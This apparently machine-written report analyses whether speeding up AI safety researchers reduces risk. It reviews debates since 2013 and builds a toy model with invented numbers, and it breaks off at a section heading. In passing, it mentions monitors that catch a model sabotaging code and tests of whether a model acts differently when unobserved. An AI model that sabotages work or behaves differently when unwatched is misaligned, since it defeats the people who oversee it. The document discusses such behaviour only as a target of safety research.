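# Does speeding up AI safety researchers reduce risk?

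## What is being asked

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, or making a system pursue what its designers intended. Capabilities research lets AI systems do more, or do the same things more cheaply. People in the two fields write similar code, run experiments on similar models and compete for the same chips, so anything that lets researchers do the same work in less time (a *speed-up intervention*) rarely helps only one field. People who worry about advanced AI have disagreed since at least 2013 over whether such interventions make the world safer.

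Suppose a small team builds a tool that sets up experiments, catches bugs and plots results. With it, every safety researcher works 1.5 times as fast, so a three-month project takes two months. The team then puts the tool online for anyone to use. Practitioners guess at gains of roughly this size. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher's post about their own project, gives 1.5 to 2 times as a possible speedup from six to twelve months of better tooling. That figure is one person's unmeasured impression of one line of work, but it makes the case realistic.

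With the tool, safety researchers could do in ten years what used to take fifteen. But AI companies can download it too, and they employ far more researchers than the safety field, along with engineers who can fit it into the company's own systems. If those researchers also speed up, and dangerous systems arrive sooner as a result, safety researchers will get more done each month but have fewer months to work. The total amount of safety work done before those systems arrive could then rise, fall or stay the same.

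Some people would lose time and get little or nothing in return. The post *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* argues against a related idea, improving the AI skills that safety research needs most. It points to work that depends on calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development or raising money for a promising new technique. A better experiment tool does very little for a campaigner, who still loses months if the deadline moves closer.

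### Kinds of speed-up

Proposals for making researchers faster fall roughly into five kinds:

- Software tools, such as code libraries, experiment trackers and literature search.
- AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, for example writing an experiment, running it and reporting the result.
- Coaching and human assistants, which help a researcher plan, drop unpromising work early and hand off chores.
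- Better access to models or computing power, so that an experiment finishes in an hour instead of a day, or becomes possible at all.
- Cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs, devices or other methods that improve memory, attention or reasoning.

Some kinds of help spread more easily than others. An hour of coaching goes to one person, and a grant of computing time goes to whoever receives it, but software costs almost nothing to copy. PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, is a good precedent because both alignment and capabilities researchers use it daily. In *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum discussion of where the line between the two fields runs, one contributor lists PyTorch, along with faster and cheaper chips, as progress in capabilities but not in alignment. The same discussion shows that the line depends on the definition of "capabilities". If the word means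 anything that makes an AI more useful to a customer, alignment research becomes a small part of capabilities research, since customers also want systems that do as they intend.

AI agents need separate treatment because they are a product of capabilities research. Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* notes that alignment researchers can already use the same general AI tools for coding, writing and brainstorming as everyone else, and the same engineering tools as other machine-learning researchers. He also anticipates systems that handle most of the research process, from proposing and criticising ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results. A system built to do this for safety could also do capabilities research, and many of its limitations would be the same in both fields. Among these limitations, *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* lists poor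 judgement about evidence, weakness at messy conceptual reasoning, and unreliability on tasks with no correct answer to check against. Fixing any of these to help safety would probably help capabilities research too. The post says that narrower skills, such as philosophy, might help safety more, but that it is doubtful anyone can train them in isolation.

Speeding up researchers is different from hiring more of them. A hundred researchers working 1.5 times as fast do as much work as a hundred and fifty at the old speed. But when each step of a project needs the result of the last, working faster can shorten the project, while adding people doesn't help much. Hiring fifty people also adds them only to safety, whatever some of them do later in their careers, while publishing a tool speeds up everyone who uses it, including people in the other field.

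### What AI progress depends on

How much it matters to speed up capabilities researchers depends on what else AI progress needs. One input is *compute*, meaning computation done on chips. Its uses include producing a model (training compute) and trying out ideas beforehand on smaller models or in shorter runs (experiment compute). Developers also need data to train on, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and the labour of researchers and engineers.

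Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, link these inputs in a chain. Labour and experiment compute go into finding better algorithms. Better algorithms, together with training compute and data, produce more capable models. These models raise economic output, which pays for more compute. They define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a method that halves the compute needed doubles the efficiency. Improvement on this measure is called *algorithmic progress*. They report that, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

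The chain also contains a loop, because AI models now help find the next algorithms. The authors roughly estimate that each one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of model ability, has recently raised the productivity of AI research by about 9%. At 15%, the loop would keep accelerating even with no growth in staff or chips. The authors say the figure has been rising and treat their estimate as a first draft. In a short commentary published by METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, two of them call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in their model. Any speed-up from AI agents would come through this relationship.

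Experiment compute is easy to overlook because the public hears mainly about the large training run that produces a named model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock-market filings disclosed their spending. At all three, the final run took less than half of the research compute. Much of the rest went on experiments at various scales, which need researchers to think of them and chips to run them.

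If a laboratory already has more ideas than chips to test them on, making its researchers faster mostly lengthens the queue of untested ideas. When people say that capabilities progress tracks hardware, they mean that its rate follows the growth of computing power and depends little on the pace of the researchers. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports interviews by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Most of the researchers interviewed named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one described just such a backlog. They were discussing a hypothetical future with abundant research labour, though, so their answers are weaker evidence about an ordinary tool released today. Researchers with more time to think might also shorten the queue by choosing better experiments or finding ways to learn the same thing from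 smaller ones. How far thinking can substitute for chips is an empirical question, and the effect of speeding up researchers depends a good deal on the answer.

Hardware progress also depends on people, who design chips, build data centres and decide to pay for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed ever more research effort, so growth in computing power depends on a growing amount of human work. It also depends on investors. Epoch AI, working from press reports, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion and its revenue at $4.5 billion, and someone had to fund the difference. A coding tool that spreads widely enough will reach chip designers too, and investors who see an impressive model may pay for more chips. The contrast between hardware and human effort is therefore a matter of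 degree, and largely of how quickly a change in researchers' speed affects capabilities. The effect appears within months if better algorithms are enough, but only after years if the change has to pass through new chips and buildings.

Two simplified worlds show the extremes of how much capabilities progress depends on researchers' speed. In a *hardware-paced world*, progress depends mainly on computing power, so faster researchers barely change its rate. A tool that speeds up safety researchers lets them do more before advanced AI arrives, and it hardly matters whether capabilities researchers have it too. In an *effort-paced world*, progress depends mainly on research labour, so faster capabilities researchers bring advanced AI sooner. If both groups use the tool, safety researchers get more done each month but have fewer months to work.

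Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous systems are ten years off and the published tool makes researchers in both fields 1.5 times as fast. If hardware alone sets the pace of progress, the ten years remain, and safety researchers do fifteen years' worth of work at the old pace. If research effort alone sets the pace, dangerous systems arrive after six years and eight months, and safety researchers do ten years' worth, the same as without the tool. If the team had kept the tool inside safety groups, safety researchers would have done fifteen years' worth in either case. The actual pace presumably depends on both hardware and effort, and the balance may change as AI systems supply more of the labour.

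### Two claims at issue

The arithmetic is based on the assumption that a safety researcher who does 1.5 times the work produces 1.5 times the safety. One of the two claims at issue is that this assumption may fail, and that where it does, speeding up researchers can either raise or lower risk.

Safety research lacks a *reliable progress method*, a way for a field to tell better work from worse and build on it. A capabilities researcher who changes a training procedure can check whether the model's score went up, keep the change if it did, and build on it in the next experiment. A safety researcher with an argument for why some future system would not deceive its operators often has no test that could settle the question. Working faster may produce more such arguments without anyone learning which are right. If faster work added nothing to useful safety progress, the field would end up with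 six years and eight months of progress instead of ten in the effort-paced world above, and its progress would be unchanged in the hardware-paced world.

That is the extreme case, and plenty of safety work does have tests. Someone who builds a monitor to catch a model sabotaging code can count how often it catches the sabotage. The safety researcher who guessed at a 1.5 to 2 times gain describes a project that became harder to measure as it went on. It began with toy models, runs of under an hour and fairly concrete metrics. After a switch to real models, the runs took more than three hours, the metrics became less clear, and more of the work was thinking about which variants were worth trying. The researcher still thought their earlier estimates of the speed-up were too low, but by less than they had thought two months before.

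Safety research might also fail to turn speed into progress for reasons that have little to do with tests. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, disputes the idea that alignment research will become more productive in step with the AI systems doing it. It argues that the main obstacles are structural and that progress depends on building up institutions. If so, a tool that makes individuals faster would not address the main constraint. But finding a reliable method for making progress itself takes research, and faster researchers might find one sooner. That possibility is a reason to call the sign of the effect ambiguous rather than negative.

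The other claim is that faster feedback helps everyone, including capabilities researchers. A *feedback signal* is evidence, such as a test score or an experimental result, that tells a researcher whether an idea worked. A good research tool helps in large part by shortening the wait for that signal. Capabilities researchers already have signals they trust, so a shorter wait leads fairly directly to progress, at least where a lack of chips isn't what limits them. They may well gain more from the tool than the safety researchers it was built for.

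A tool can also supply a signal where none existed, such as a test that shows whether a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is watching. This looks much better for safety, because it directly addresses the lack of a method and researchers working on capabilities have less use for it. They can still find some use for it, though. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities* gives reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as the standard example of an attempt at alignment that accidentally improved general capabilities.

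### Differential progress

Both claims rest on the older idea that the order in which discoveries arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive overall. *Differential progress* means advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous knowledge. According to Nielsen (2024), the term "differential technological development", though not the concept, comes from a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

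In that paper, *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argues that the world probably cannot stop a technology that is feasible and profitable, and that for some technologies a single breach of a ban could be fatal. But he thinks people can influence how fast technologies develop and, to some extent, in what order. He therefore proposes slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, so that vaccines and sensors, for instance, come before new biological weapons. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later proposed "differential intellectual progress", which covers scientific and philosophical work as well as technology. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) quotes Muehlhauser's application of the idea to AI, which is that progress on AI safety problems should outpace progress on AI capability problems.

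On this view, even a small speed-up can be worth a lot if it changes which of two things comes first. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* makes this point about AI applications that reduce risk. The published tool is harder to judge because it speeds up both safety and capabilities research. According to Bostrom's paper, developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security unless a responsible country makes them. But a tool that makes every researcher 1.5 times as fast need not advance both fields equally. Safety can pull ahead if hardware sets the pace of progress, but it falls behind if research effort sets the pace and safety lacks a reliable method for making progress.

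Early opinions on general-purpose help were divided. Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation and information technology among the developments with wide potential to reduce risk, because they could make people smarter individually and collectively. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay listed cognitive enhancement, and faster technology in general, among the areas where it is unclear whether the effect is positive or negative.

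## Arguments since 2013 about speeding up everyone's research

Economic growth is about the broadest speed-up possible, since it reaches safety researchers, capabilities researchers and everyone who supplies them. Eliezer Yudkowsky (June 2013) asked in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* whether slower growth would be good news. FAI stands for "friendly AI", his term for AI that reliably serves human interests. He called the dangerous alternative unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on the theory of friendly AI, and he couldn't recall anyone in the field having debated the question.

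### The case for a slower economy

Yudkowsky pictured a race that goes well if someone builds friendly AI before someone else builds unfriendly AI. He thought the most likely reason to lose was the *serial depth* of the safety problem, meaning how many insights have to come one after another because each depends on the last. He mainly had in mind a theory of how an AI could rewrite itself repeatedly and still keep its original goals, which can't be split into ten parts for ten people to work on separately.

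He thought unfriendly AI was easier to divide up, because developers can cobble it together from pieces that many people work on in parallel. They can also use brute computing power in place of understanding, which people who need a theory are less able to do. Growth supplies more people and more computers, so it brings unfriendly AI closer, while the chain of safety insights takes about as long as before. He wrote that he would rather live in a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 than in one where it was due in 2035.

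He anticipated the replies that growth gives altruists more money to spend on safety and produces more geniuses, some of whom will work on it. He answered that the same growth also funds AI research in general and produces geniuses there too. He made a similar argument about *intelligence amplification*, technology that makes people smarter. A richer world might get it sooner, but the general scientific progress behind it would also bring unfriendly AI sooner. Safety researchers might then get less done before amplification arrives, and the smarter people who come after it would have less time left before unfriendly AI.

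He wanted to know whether a good person should take or avoid chances to help the economy grow. He did not propose damaging the economy, which he thought would be risky and would achieve very little.

The argument holds only if growth mostly adds researchers and chips and barely changes how fast each safety researcher works. That is an odd assumption, because growth in income per person comes largely from each person getting more done.

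### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, who later co-founded the research group AI Impacts, made this objection within the month. She granted all of Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argued that economic growth favors work done in sequence over work done in parallel. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person does more work in a lifetime, so one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have divided among them. The number of AI researchers at any given time needn't change much, but each will in effect have worked for longer before being replaced by someone new who starts from ignorance. Anyone who thinks research goes better with a few people working for a long time than with many people each doing a little should therefore welcome growth.

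Yudkowsky had described growth as speeding up time, but Grace thought it was more like slowing time down, because people can do more before any given date. She gave the examples of robotic cars and better coffee lids, which leave a researcher more time for research. She suspected that people who experience growth as a rush imagine everyone else getting faster and forget that they would too. They might instead believe that growth speeds up many activities but not the ability to think and prepare. She didn't think this was obviously true, and she considered it a different argument.

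Her reply applies even better to a research tool than to growth, since a tool makes existing researchers faster without adding new ones. But it doesn't address how the deadline would change, because capabilities researchers use the same robotic cars.

Suppose safety needs three insights in strict order, each takes nine years at the present pace, and dangerous systems are twenty years away. The third insight comes seven years too late. If researchers become 1.5 times as productive, each insight takes six years.

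| Case | Years until dangerous systems | Years the three insights take | Share finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No speed-up | 20 | 27 | 74% |
| Speed-up, deadline fixed | 20 | 18 | All, with two years to spare |
| Speed-up, deadline shrinks with productivity | 13.3 | 18 | 74% |
| Deadline shrinks as much, but insights take 8 years each | 13.3 | 24 | 56% |

Grace is right if the deadline is fixed, since the speed-up then turns failure into success. If the deadline shrinks in proportion to the speed-up, the gain disappears. In the last row, which covers the possibility she set aside, the tool speeds up coding a great deal and hard thinking hardly at all, and safety researchers end up further behind than when they started.

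So her conclusion holds only if the deadline moves less than researchers' productivity does, as it would if hardware sets the pace. One commenter under Yudkowsky's post argued that a faster economy would leave the growth of computing power roughly unchanged, because semiconductor research already had all the money it could use and so had probably exhausted the gains from parallel work. Yudkowsky answered that unfriendly AI depends mostly on the total volume of research people do in parallel, so growth matters even if chips improve on a fixed schedule. In this report's terms, he thought an effort-paced world more likely, though he plainly thought hardware mattered too. Asked about a world where chips improved by only 4 or 5% a year, he guessed that it would have a much higher chance of survival, because people would have to build AI with better algorithms on much weaker machines. Neither he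 nor the commenter offered data on how much research labour contributes to progress, and the later estimates come from a very different industry.

### Is safety research more serial?

*A note about differential technological development* (2022) illustrates the serial argument with a toy model in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can divide 900 of these among themselves in five-year pieces. The remaining 100 form four pieces of twenty-five years each, and adding people can't shorten any of them. If advanced AI is twenty-six years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for the twenty-five-year pieces, even if all 900 of the shareable years get done in exchange. The author was arguing against researchers who defend work that advances capabilities by saying it advances alignment more. In his view, they use up scarce calendar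 time to get shareable labour, which isn't scarce.

In the same model, the result is different for a tool that makes everyone 1.1 times as fast. A piece of work that would have taken 25 years now takes 22.7. If the deadline shrinks by the same factor, from 26 years to 23.6, the work still fits. The need for long serial work is therefore an objection to a speed-up only if tools can't make that work faster.

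The post gives a reason to think so. Its author argues that technical fields often build up around slightly wrong concepts, which are replaced only when a new generation arrives that is trained in the existing methods but young enough to look at the problem afresh. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics, and thinks alignment may have to go through it several times. Coding assistants can't make a new generation grow up faster. Grace counted it as a loss when an experienced researcher gives way to a newcomer, but on this view newcomers are how a field corrects its concepts. His other example of serial work is a researcher who withdraws for a few years to rebuild the concepts of a subject, and a good tool or coach might save some of that time. All of this rests on impressions of a few famous episodes, which seems a weak basis for a number like twenty-five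 years.

Not all safety research has to be done in sequence. The post puts observations of how current systems behave near the parallel end, since many people can make them at once. It puts theories of minds or of optimisation near the serial end, and much current work in between. The most parallel case its author can imagine is a very large number of people studying the first artificial mind with tools that show what it is thinking, though he doubts the field will get that far. If alignment is solved that way, the serial argument is much weaker. A commenter added that even research into the inner workings of models has steps that depend on earlier ones, such as working out how to interpret a given type of network at all.

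Paul Christiano, who later became one of the best-known alignment researchers, doubted the premise in the 2013 thread. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was assuming one particular account of how the important problems get solved. On most other accounts the worry about parallel work doesn't arise, and on some, parallel work is good. He compared it to building a dam. Engineers had better understand a dam before they build it, but it would be strange to conclude that more engineers make the dam less safe because one of them might stumble on an ad hoc way to build it. In a later podcast interview, he seems to have completely rejected the idea that safety research is less parallel.

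The dam comparison works if all the extra engineers want to understand the dam, but Yudkowsky feared that most of the new researchers would work on AI without caring whether it was safe. So whether work can be done in parallel or must be done in sequence probably matters less than how many people each field attracts. The commenter owencb argued roughly this. He said that institutions such as peer review already help people divide up work that looks serial, so an extra safety researcher may be only slightly less useful than the argument implies. He thought it mattered more how strongly each field responds to growth. He leaned towards thinking that a richer society spends proportionally more on things that are luxuries in the short term, among which he counted AI safety.

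Someone in the *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* thread wondered whether the premise arose because people see their own work as serial when they know it up close, and other people's as parallel when they don't. To check, they suggested asking whether two copies of oneself working for six months would get more done than one working for a year, and then asking the same about somebody in another field. A capabilities researcher might well give the same answer as a safety researcher.

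### What keeps its old pace

Christiano argued more generally that the effect of growth depends on what it doesn't speed up, because if everything sped up equally, only the dates would change. Growth doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters. He thought it speeds up wars and accidents somewhat, but less than proportionally. People's deliberate efforts speed up the most, and since people mostly try to do good things, growth should help on balance. Fewer wars and disasters would happen before the world reached any given level of technology.

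Yudkowsky asked what this had to do with AI. Christiano answered that people make worse decisions when they are trying to win a war or hold a society together, and might run a less safe system when they could have waited. He said better education and better public argument would help in much the same way, though he was reluctant to spell out detailed scenarios.

The computer engineer Wei Dai used the same kind of reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. In his example, unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and gets ten a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 and gets one. Unfriendly AI then arrives in a hundred years without growth, or in about thirty-five if both kinds of work grow by 5% a year. Safety researchers finish roughly 100 units in either case, a twentieth of what they need, so growth doesn't reduce the research they complete. But it removes about sixty-five years in which something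 could change the odds.

Yudkowsky's candidate for that something was the community of people worried about such risks. It was growing faster than the economy, so every extra year left it larger relative to everything else. Owencb called this the strongest argument against growth. He added that a faster economy probably makes the community grow faster too, by an amount nobody knew how to measure. If the community's growth sped up as much as the economy's, the argument would fail.

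Christiano and Wei Dai thus disagree mainly about whether hazards or safeguards make up more of what doesn't speed up when research does. Bostrom makes a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in some condition, such as being exposed to asteroids, whereas a *step risk* comes with a particular transition, such as the arrival of AI smarter than people. Hurrying reduces state risks but may leave less time to prepare for the step. Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI, which favours going slowly.

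*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's guide to part of chapter 14 of Bostrom's book, includes a dissent from Kenzi Amodei. Amodei argued that something must usually stop civilisations from spreading among the stars, since nobody has seen any sign of them doing so. AI is a poor candidate for this obstacle, because an AI that took over its planet and then colonised space would be just as visible as its makers. Amodei concluded that other dangers, especially ones that arrive before AI, deserve more weight than Bostrom gave them. The inference depends on a disputed kind of reasoning about where observers should expect to find themselves. A commenter also noted that an AI could destroy a civilisation without going on to colonise space.

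Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about the size of the effect. Christiano broke Yudkowsky's argument into five claims, including that AI would arrive quite soon, that relevant work was already under way, and that a 1% boost to the economy would noticeably change how parallel that work was. He gave each claim at most an even chance and all five together less than 1%. He roughly estimated that 1% more productivity would make the future 0.00002% worse, a harm that any other effect of growth could easily outweigh. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable once someone splits it into enough claims. He thought some of the five were unnecessary and put the rest at odds between 2 to 1 and 10 to 1 in favour. Multiplied together, his estimates give a probability between 50% and 66%.

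Christiano's objection is much stronger against economic growth than against a tool for AI researchers. General economic growth affects AI research only slightly, and he was right that growth in 1600 mainly affected other things. A tool for running experiments affects AI research directly and immediately. It was reasonable in 2013 to doubt whether relevant work had begun, but that doubt is hard to defend now.

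### Better minds and faster chips

General growth makes chips cheaper and may also make people smarter, and the two effects may deserve different treatment. *Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's view of hardware as mostly negative. Faster chips bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers succeed with less understanding and more brute force. They also give a better chance to small projects, which are less likely to be careful. If powerful chips are already plentiful when someone finds the right algorithm (a *hardware overhang*), the final leap could also be faster, with mixed consequences.

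Bostrom acknowledged that hardware had brought benefits, including the internet, without which the community studying AI risk might not have formed. But he thought existing machines were probably good enough to provide such benefits. The reading guide questions this, since people in the 1800s could have said the same about their machines. Bostrom's verdict on hardware depends on whose interests count. More hardware looks bad from an impersonal standpoint, but faster progress has more appeal for people who care mainly about those alive today, because advanced technology might arrive in time to save them from dying.

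Making people smarter might, however, help make AI safer. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, credited Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, with the idea that intelligence amplification could make AI development depend more on designers' understanding, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge. If so, capabilities researchers would work faster, but they would also rely more on understanding what they build, which would give them a better chance of making it safe. Muehlhauser thought the point was correct but too small to decide the outcome.

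It was one of five considerations he set out in September 2013, which he described as quickly sketched thoughts. Another was that friendly AI might be so hard that only a large team with IQs above 200 could build it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI given a few more decades, plenty of computing power and some trial and error. In that case, amplification would have to come first. He doubted that friendly AI was that hard. He guessed that ordinary very clever people could probably solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't racing against people working on an easier one.

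He also considered keeping the technology secret so that only safety researchers and their supporters could use it. He thought this would be very hard unless the method carried something like a 10% chance of cancer, which a few devoted people might accept but the rest of the AI field would not. Another hope was that amplification would make people more rational and better at philosophy, so more of them would notice the danger. He wasn't convinced the effect would be large, because he had met too many people with high IQs and what he considered terrible ideas about AI.

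Muehlhauser thought two considerations mattered most. One was his worry about a shortage of philosophical skill. The other was that any powerful method would spread widely and speed up science and the economy in general. Whether this was good depended on Yudkowsky's original question, and Muehlhauser leaned, "sadly", towards the view that slower progress is better. He admitted feeling glee at some economic news before remembering that, by his own reasoning, it was bad.

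Bostrom was optimistic about enhancement early on, but he added more caveats in *Superintelligence*. Enhancement is itself a route to superintelligence and carries some of the same danger, but it could also prepare people for machine superintelligence. A machine is probably easier to control when its controllers are closer to it in ability.

### Benson-Tilsen on both sides

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, discussed the question in two posts in 2025. He has in mind a large increase, perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points, most likely through genetic choices made before birth. He assumes anyone can have it. He thinks reserving it for people with good intentions is largely infeasible and ethically fraught, which rules out the kind of secrecy Muehlhauser considered.

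*HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification, and X-risk is existential risk) gives the hopeful case. Its shortest argument is a reversal test. Making people less intelligent wouldn't lower the risk from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level were the best one, so making people more intelligent probably would lower it. The first premise is the weak point, because if research effort determines how fast AI advances, less intelligent researchers would take longer to build dangerous AI, and people disagree about whether that delay would be worth the loss in safety research. In 2013 someone asked Yudkowsky, perhaps not very seriously, whether worlds with dumber politicians had a better chance. He said yes, if their only effect was to slow the economy or cut science funding.

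A better argument in the same post is that additional brainpower should help safety research more than capabilities research. People who want a powerful AI of any kind can keep trying and learn from each failure, but people who want a safe one may get only one attempt, since the first serious mistake could kill everybody. They therefore have to solve the problem by thinking ahead. Benson-Tilsen also hopes that smarter leaders of capabilities research would see the danger for themselves, and that their colleagues would find it harder to dismiss a large number of obviously smarter people who were all worried.

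His argument about foresight holds only if safety really lacks useful tests and the people who gain the extra brainpower use it on safety. In *HIA and X-risk part 2* he collects reasons to doubt that they would, while warning that he doesn't believe all of them. Clever people like technical puzzles, and AI research offers those along with money and status. Exploratory research, which brings new ideas about how to build AI, might gain even more from brainpower than large training projects do, and it is harder to regulate because people can do it on ordinary computers. Regulation would gain little, because persuading officials takes legwork and officials need time to absorb what they hear.

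The post also lists ways capabilities research makes better use of talent. Capabilities researchers have more experiments to run, and they can combine a new training method with many existing designs. An alignment result often just shows that some approach won't work, which helps only people who already understand the other constraints. Alignment may also demand patience and a willingness to find holes in one's own reasoning, which correlate less with IQ than technical skill does. For these reasons, Benson-Tilsen expects alignment to benefit most from methods that produce more *extremely* smart people, while capabilities research can use any number of fairly smart ones.

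Even an equal speed-up wouldn't rescue alignment if it is losing now, as in the third row of the table above.

But amplification might let people solve problems that they couldn't solve just by working faster. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen argues that guiding the creation of advanced AI will probably require solving philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the few decades available. He wants many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above the average, a level that about one person in a trillion would reach by chance. If he is right, making today's researchers faster achieves little, because the problems are beyond them at any realistic speed. If Muehlhauser was right that ordinary clever people could get there eventually, there is no such intelligence threshold, and enhancement is subject to the same race as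 other speed-ups. Nobody has shown that a threshold exists, or where it would lie. Either way, the argument gives little support to coding assistants or coaching, because neither gives anyone thoughts of a new kind.

A commenter with an assumed IQ of 145 raised the objection that seems to have troubled Benson-Tilsen most. By the commenter's first estimate, about eleven million people are smarter than that, and almost none of them work on AI risk even now. Later estimates in the thread ranged from about one million to 7.5 million. Ten years earlier, one could suppose that these people had never thought about AI, but that no longer explains their absence. Perhaps, then, intelligence does little for strategic judgement, and amplification would mostly create more strategic problems for people who are no better at handling them. Benson-Tilsen called this probably his most important uncertainty.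 He still expected to conclude that amplification is valuable, though he thought it also made good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture more important.

Timing may matter more than any of this. Benson-Tilsen thinks roughly $200 million to $1 billion could make strong amplification technically possible within five to ten years, after which the children would have to grow up. Another commenter guessed about fifty years in all, but admitted the guess was wild. *HIA and X-risk part 1* credits Yudkowsky with the strategy of delaying advanced AI first, so that the smarter generation has time to solve alignment. A ban that held would fix the deadline much as a hardware limit would, and would make Grace's reply correct for as long as it lasted.

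## How to set out the balance

A small model can bring these arguments together. It is this report's own illustration, with made-up numbers, and it uses four quantities:

- The speed-up, *m*. Safety researchers become *m* times as fast, so *m* = 1.5 for the experiment tool in the opening example.
- The *spillover*, *s*. Capabilities researchers become *m*^*s* times as fast. If *s* = 1 they gain as much as safety researchers, and if *s* = 0 they gain nothing.
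- The *responsiveness of capabilities*, *a*. This is the percentage rise in the rate of capabilities progress when its researchers work 1% faster and hardware stays the same. It is 0 if hardware alone sets the pace and 1 if research effort alone does.
- The *responsiveness of safety*, *b*. This is the percentage rise in the rate of useful safety progress when safety researchers work 1% faster. It is 0 if extra speed adds nothing useful.

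Capabilities researchers work *m*^*s* times as fast, so capabilities progress runs (*m*^*s*)^*a*, or *m*^(*a*·*s*), times as fast. If a fixed amount of progress separates today's systems from dangerous ones, the time left changes by a factor of *m*^(−*a*·*s*). Safety researchers meanwhile make *m*^*b* times as much useful progress each month. Total progress is the monthly rate multiplied by the time, so the safety progress made before dangerous systems arrive changes by a factor of

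*m*^*b* × *m*^(−*a*·*s*) = *m*^(*b* − *a*·*s*).

The tool helps on this measure only if *b* is greater than *a*·*s*. A larger speed-up increases the benefit or harm but doesn't affect which of the two results.

Two papers propose similar tests. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) judges research by whether it improves the balance between safety and capabilities, because more capable systems can help or harm safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that if competing developers are all alike, cheaper computing makes them safer only when an equal increase in spending on safety and performance raises safety more than performance.

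### Four cases

The table uses *m* = 1.5 throughout.

| Situation | *a* | *s* | *b* | Time left | Safety progress per month | Safety progress in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware mostly sets the pace, and safety uses speed well | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | −8% | +33% | +22% |
| Effort mostly sets the pace, and safety uses speed poorly | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | −28% | +13% | −18% |
| Effort mostly sets the pace, safety uses speed poorly, but the tool hardly spreads | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −3% | +13% | +9% |
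| Hardware mostly sets the pace, and safety can barely use speed | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | −8% | +4% | −4% |

Suppose dangerous systems are ten years away without the tool. In the top row, everyone gets the tool, but capabilities researchers spend much of the time they save waiting for chips. Dangerous systems arrive after 9.2 years, and safety researchers make a little over twelve years' worth of progress in that time. People who build research tools presumably hope this is their situation.

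When the pace of progress depends mostly on effort, the same published tool brings the arrival of dangerous systems forward to 7.2 years. Safety researchers do their tasks 1.5 times as fast, but much of the extra work produces nothing useful, so they make only 13% more useful progress a month. By the time dangerous systems arrive, they have made about as much progress as they would have made in 8.2 years at their original pace. Nobody in the field would notice a problem, because every month would look more productive than before.

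Keeping the tool mostly inside safety groups turns that loss into a gain. Capabilities research as a whole then speeds up by about 4%, and dangerous systems arrive only about four months sooner. Some spillover is acceptable. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.3, the tool breaks even at *s* = 0.375, so capabilities researchers could become about 16% faster before publishing the tool did net harm.

People tend to overlook the bottom row, where the tool leaves safety worse off even though hardware sets the pace of capabilities progress. Capabilities researchers can't do much with the speed-up, but it still shortens the time available for safety work by 8%. The safety field makes only 4% more progress a month, which isn't enough to make up for the lost time.

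However, *b* could be low because safety research makes steady progress that depends on slow reflection, in which case losing 8% of the time is a real loss. It may also be low because the research makes almost no progress at any speed, in which case a 4% reduction in that progress hardly matters. The formula gives proportions, so it can't distinguish a field that is nearly finished from one that has barely begun. The sizes of *a*, *b* and *s* are empirical questions, which later sections take in turn.

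### Growing compute softens the loss

The formula treats capabilities progress as steady, but computing power keeps growing. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes this growth in a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The model covers a period that starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed, and compute doubles every six months.

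Halving the share of compute that goes to capabilities research delays the end to 22.1 months. In Gan's model, halving research compute cuts the pace by about 29%, which would delay the end to about 25.5 months if progress were steady. The delay is shorter because a slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more chips than a faster one would have had.

The same thing happens in reverse with a speed-up. In the table's most harmful case, Gan's equation gives about 14.6 months instead of the original 18, while assuming steady progress gives 13. Safety progress then falls by about 9% instead of 18%. The simple formula therefore probably overstates the time lost to a published tool, at least while compute grows this quickly.

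### Work that needs calendar time

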